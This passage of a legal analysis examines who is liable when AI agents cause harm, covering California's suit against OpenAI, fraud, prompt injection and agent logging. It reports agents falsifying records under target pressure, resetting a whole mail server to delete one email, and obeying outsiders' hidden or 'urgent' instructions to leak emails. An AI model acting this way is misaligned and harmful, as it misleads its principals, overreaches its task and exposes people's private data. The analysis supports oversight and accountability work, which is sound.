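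California alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and misled people about its testing. Bonta wants a court to order changes, make OpenAI give up profits, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. The total would be far larger if the court counted every misled user as a violation. Otherwise, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

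The case may do little to settle who is responsible for harm that an agent does on a user's orders. OpenAI was evaluating these agents itself, so no customer could share the blame. It had also turned off safeguards that customers normally face. A developer whose customer committed a crime could cite those safeguards, and any lies the customer told to get past them, in its defense. And the suit is in a trial court, whose decision wouldn't bind other courts.

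Bonta's argument for foreseeability could also apply to ordinary misuse, however. He notes that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Victims of ordinary misuse could similarly cite developers' reports on criminal customers to show that the developers knew what might happen. That would help victims, but also give companies a reason to publish less.

The nonprofit's suit tests the law on agents' acts more directly. The group argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It relies on section 1714.46 and California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a system or causes someone else to access it. Section 1714.46 prevents OpenAI from arguing that the agents acted on their own, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI knew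 what they were doing. The group also wasn't the victim of the hack, and the injury it claims is the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing people about the incident. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

### When the user orders a crime

Responsibility is clearest when a user knowingly orders a crime. Prosecutors generally have to prove what a defendant knew or intended, and an instruction to steal patient records is direct evidence of both. If the user instead pretends to own the medical practice, the conversation contains no confession, but the lie helps to prove intent once investigators show that the claim was false. A thief who works only with agents may avoid a conspiracy charge, which generally requires an agreement with another person, but the theft is still a crime.

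The developer could have prevented the theft by refusing, but it had no reliable way to tell the stranger from the dentist. A court would therefore struggle to find that the developer intended harm, or even that it was careless, if its safeguards were reasonable. The developer's position is much worse if it had already flagged the account and done nothing. Bot Mutiny reports that British Columbia is making a similar argument about a chatbot in a lawsuit against OpenAI, alleging that the company could have prevented a school shooting by warning the police about the shooter's use of ChatGPT. If the province wins, companies will have a strong reason to report more of their users, including some innocent ones.

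### When a vague goal leads to a crime

The dentist who tells an agent to get as much money as possible from the insurers hasn't asked for false claims. Under the rule for human agents, a billing clerk would have authority to make false claims only if the clerk could reasonably believe that the dentist wanted them. A clerk normally couldn't, so the dentist can say that the agent exceeded its authority. The insurers could still expect their money back, but a fraud conviction would generally require proof that the dentist knew about the false claims or meant the agent to make them.

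The user's later conduct may be better evidence of intent than the instruction. If the agent reported billing for 40 crowns in a month when the dentist had fitted 25, and the dentist told it to carry on, a jury could infer that the dentist knew the bills were false. If the dentist never read the report, intent is much harder to prove. People in experiments cheated most when they could do so without asking for it outright, so a rule that depends on intent will miss many of the people most tempted to cheat.

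Civil law can avoid this difficulty. An analysis by the California Legislature describes the state's existing rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause deliberately or through a lack of ordinary care. A dentist who lets an agent submit claims without checking any of them is arguably careless, whatever the dentist intended.

The developer could have prevented the fraud too. In tests of agents under pressure to meet a target, some models falsified records and others never did. An insurer could use results like these to argue that the agent was defective because a safer design was available.

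### When the user could not have recognized the harm

Suppose the dentist asks an agent to test every system the practice uses. The appointment software runs on another company's computers, and the agent's tests take it offline for 200 other practices. A professional tester would have asked the software company for permission, but the dentist didn't know permission was needed. The dentist had no criminal intent, and a hacking law that requires people to act "knowingly" would be hard to apply.

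It is less clear whether the dentist was careless. Courts usually compare people with a reasonably careful person rather than excusing them for inexperience. But if the provider advertised the agent to people who know nothing about networks, the dentist could reasonably expect it to handle network matters. The agent could also have detected that the computers belonged to someone else. This is the strongest case for making the provider pay, since the dentist bought the agent because they lacked the knowledge to prevent the mistake.

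A court would still have to decide how careful an agent should be. Cheong and colleagues point out that courts judge surgeons and lawyers against the norms of their professions, while AI agents have no such norms. Benchmark scores rank models but don't define acceptable conduct. The researchers cite an agent that reset an entire mail server to delete one email, which would be careless by almost any standard. In harder cases, courts could ask what a competent human would have done, but the comparison may not help if the agent works much faster than a person or makes a very unusual mistake.

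A provider could protect itself by having the agent ask whether the dentist has the software company's permission. If the dentist says yes without checking, much of the responsibility returns to the dentist. This works only if the question is specific, because a general warning that the agent may make mistakes wouldn't tell the dentist what to check.

### When someone else takes over the agent

If instructions hidden on a web page make the dentist's agent send the patient list to a criminal, the criminal intended the harm. The dentist's own instructions would show a legitimate task. But the criminal may be abroad or anonymous, so the patients will probably seek compensation from the practice and the developer.

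The developer is better placed than the dentist to prevent this. Agents treat everything they read as possible input to their decisions and can't reliably verify who is giving an instruction. Cheong and colleagues describe agents that disclosed 124 emails, including medical records and bank details, after someone other than the owner called a request urgent. In another case, an agent recognized that it should consult its owner but complied with the outsider anyway. Developers know about this weakness, so they would struggle to argue that they couldn't foresee the harm.

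The dentist may share some of the blame for letting an agent read patient records and browse the open web at the same time. The dentist's share depends on whether the provider explained the danger. The developer could make this argument under Section 1714.46, which lets it present evidence that the criminal or the practice was at fault.

### Tracing an agent's acts to a person

Victims can use these rules only if they can find out who was behind the agent. The dentist's practice would have to establish which agent entered its network, who the agent's user was, and what that user told it to do. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines three measures that would help: identifiers that show which agent is making a request, monitoring while the agent works, and logs of what it did.

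The victim starts with the least information because it sees only the requests that reach its own systems. With an identifier for the agent, the victim could find out which company to ask. The company's log could show the instructions, and its account records could lead to the user who gave them.

Parts of this chain already exist for hosted agents. Developers have account and payment details, and proof of identity from customers with verified access. But Cheong and colleagues note that today's records are meant for debugging and don't show who shaped an agent's behavior. Records may also be deleted too soon. For example, Anthropic's 30-day retention period may be too short for a practice that discovers a theft after six weeks. If the thief used a stolen API key, the account details will be for the wrong customer. Agents can also create other agents for part of a job, and Chan and colleagues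 warn that there is no reliable way to detect this.

A thief running an open-weight model on a private machine can leave out the identifier and delete the log. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies that supply computing power could help oversee large operations of this kind. Their oversight might expose someone running hundreds of agents on rented machines, but it would miss someone using a single powerful computer of their own.

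Even when a company has the records, outsiders may not get them. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that Bonta alleges OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. A dental practice would probably find it even harder to get records than a state attorney general. Cheong and colleagues suggest shifting the burden of proof when the defendant controls the evidence. The company would then have to show that it wasn't at fault, which would give it a reason to keep good logs and produce them.

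Better records would reduce honest users' privacy. An agent that handles a person's email, banking and medical appointments leaves an unusually complete record of that person's life, which a thief could steal or a government could demand. Chan and colleagues do not recommend their measures for immediate use, partly because of the implications for privacy and the concentration of power.

Identifiers could work like license plates to limit the damage. Other people would see a number that reveals only which company runs the agent, and the company would name the user only under a court order. Its logs could list the systems the agent contacted without keeping the files it read. Such a log could show that the stranger's agent had entered the practice's network. It would be much less useful against the dentist suspected of insurance fraud, because the best evidence of what the dentist knew is in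 the conversation, which the log leaves out.
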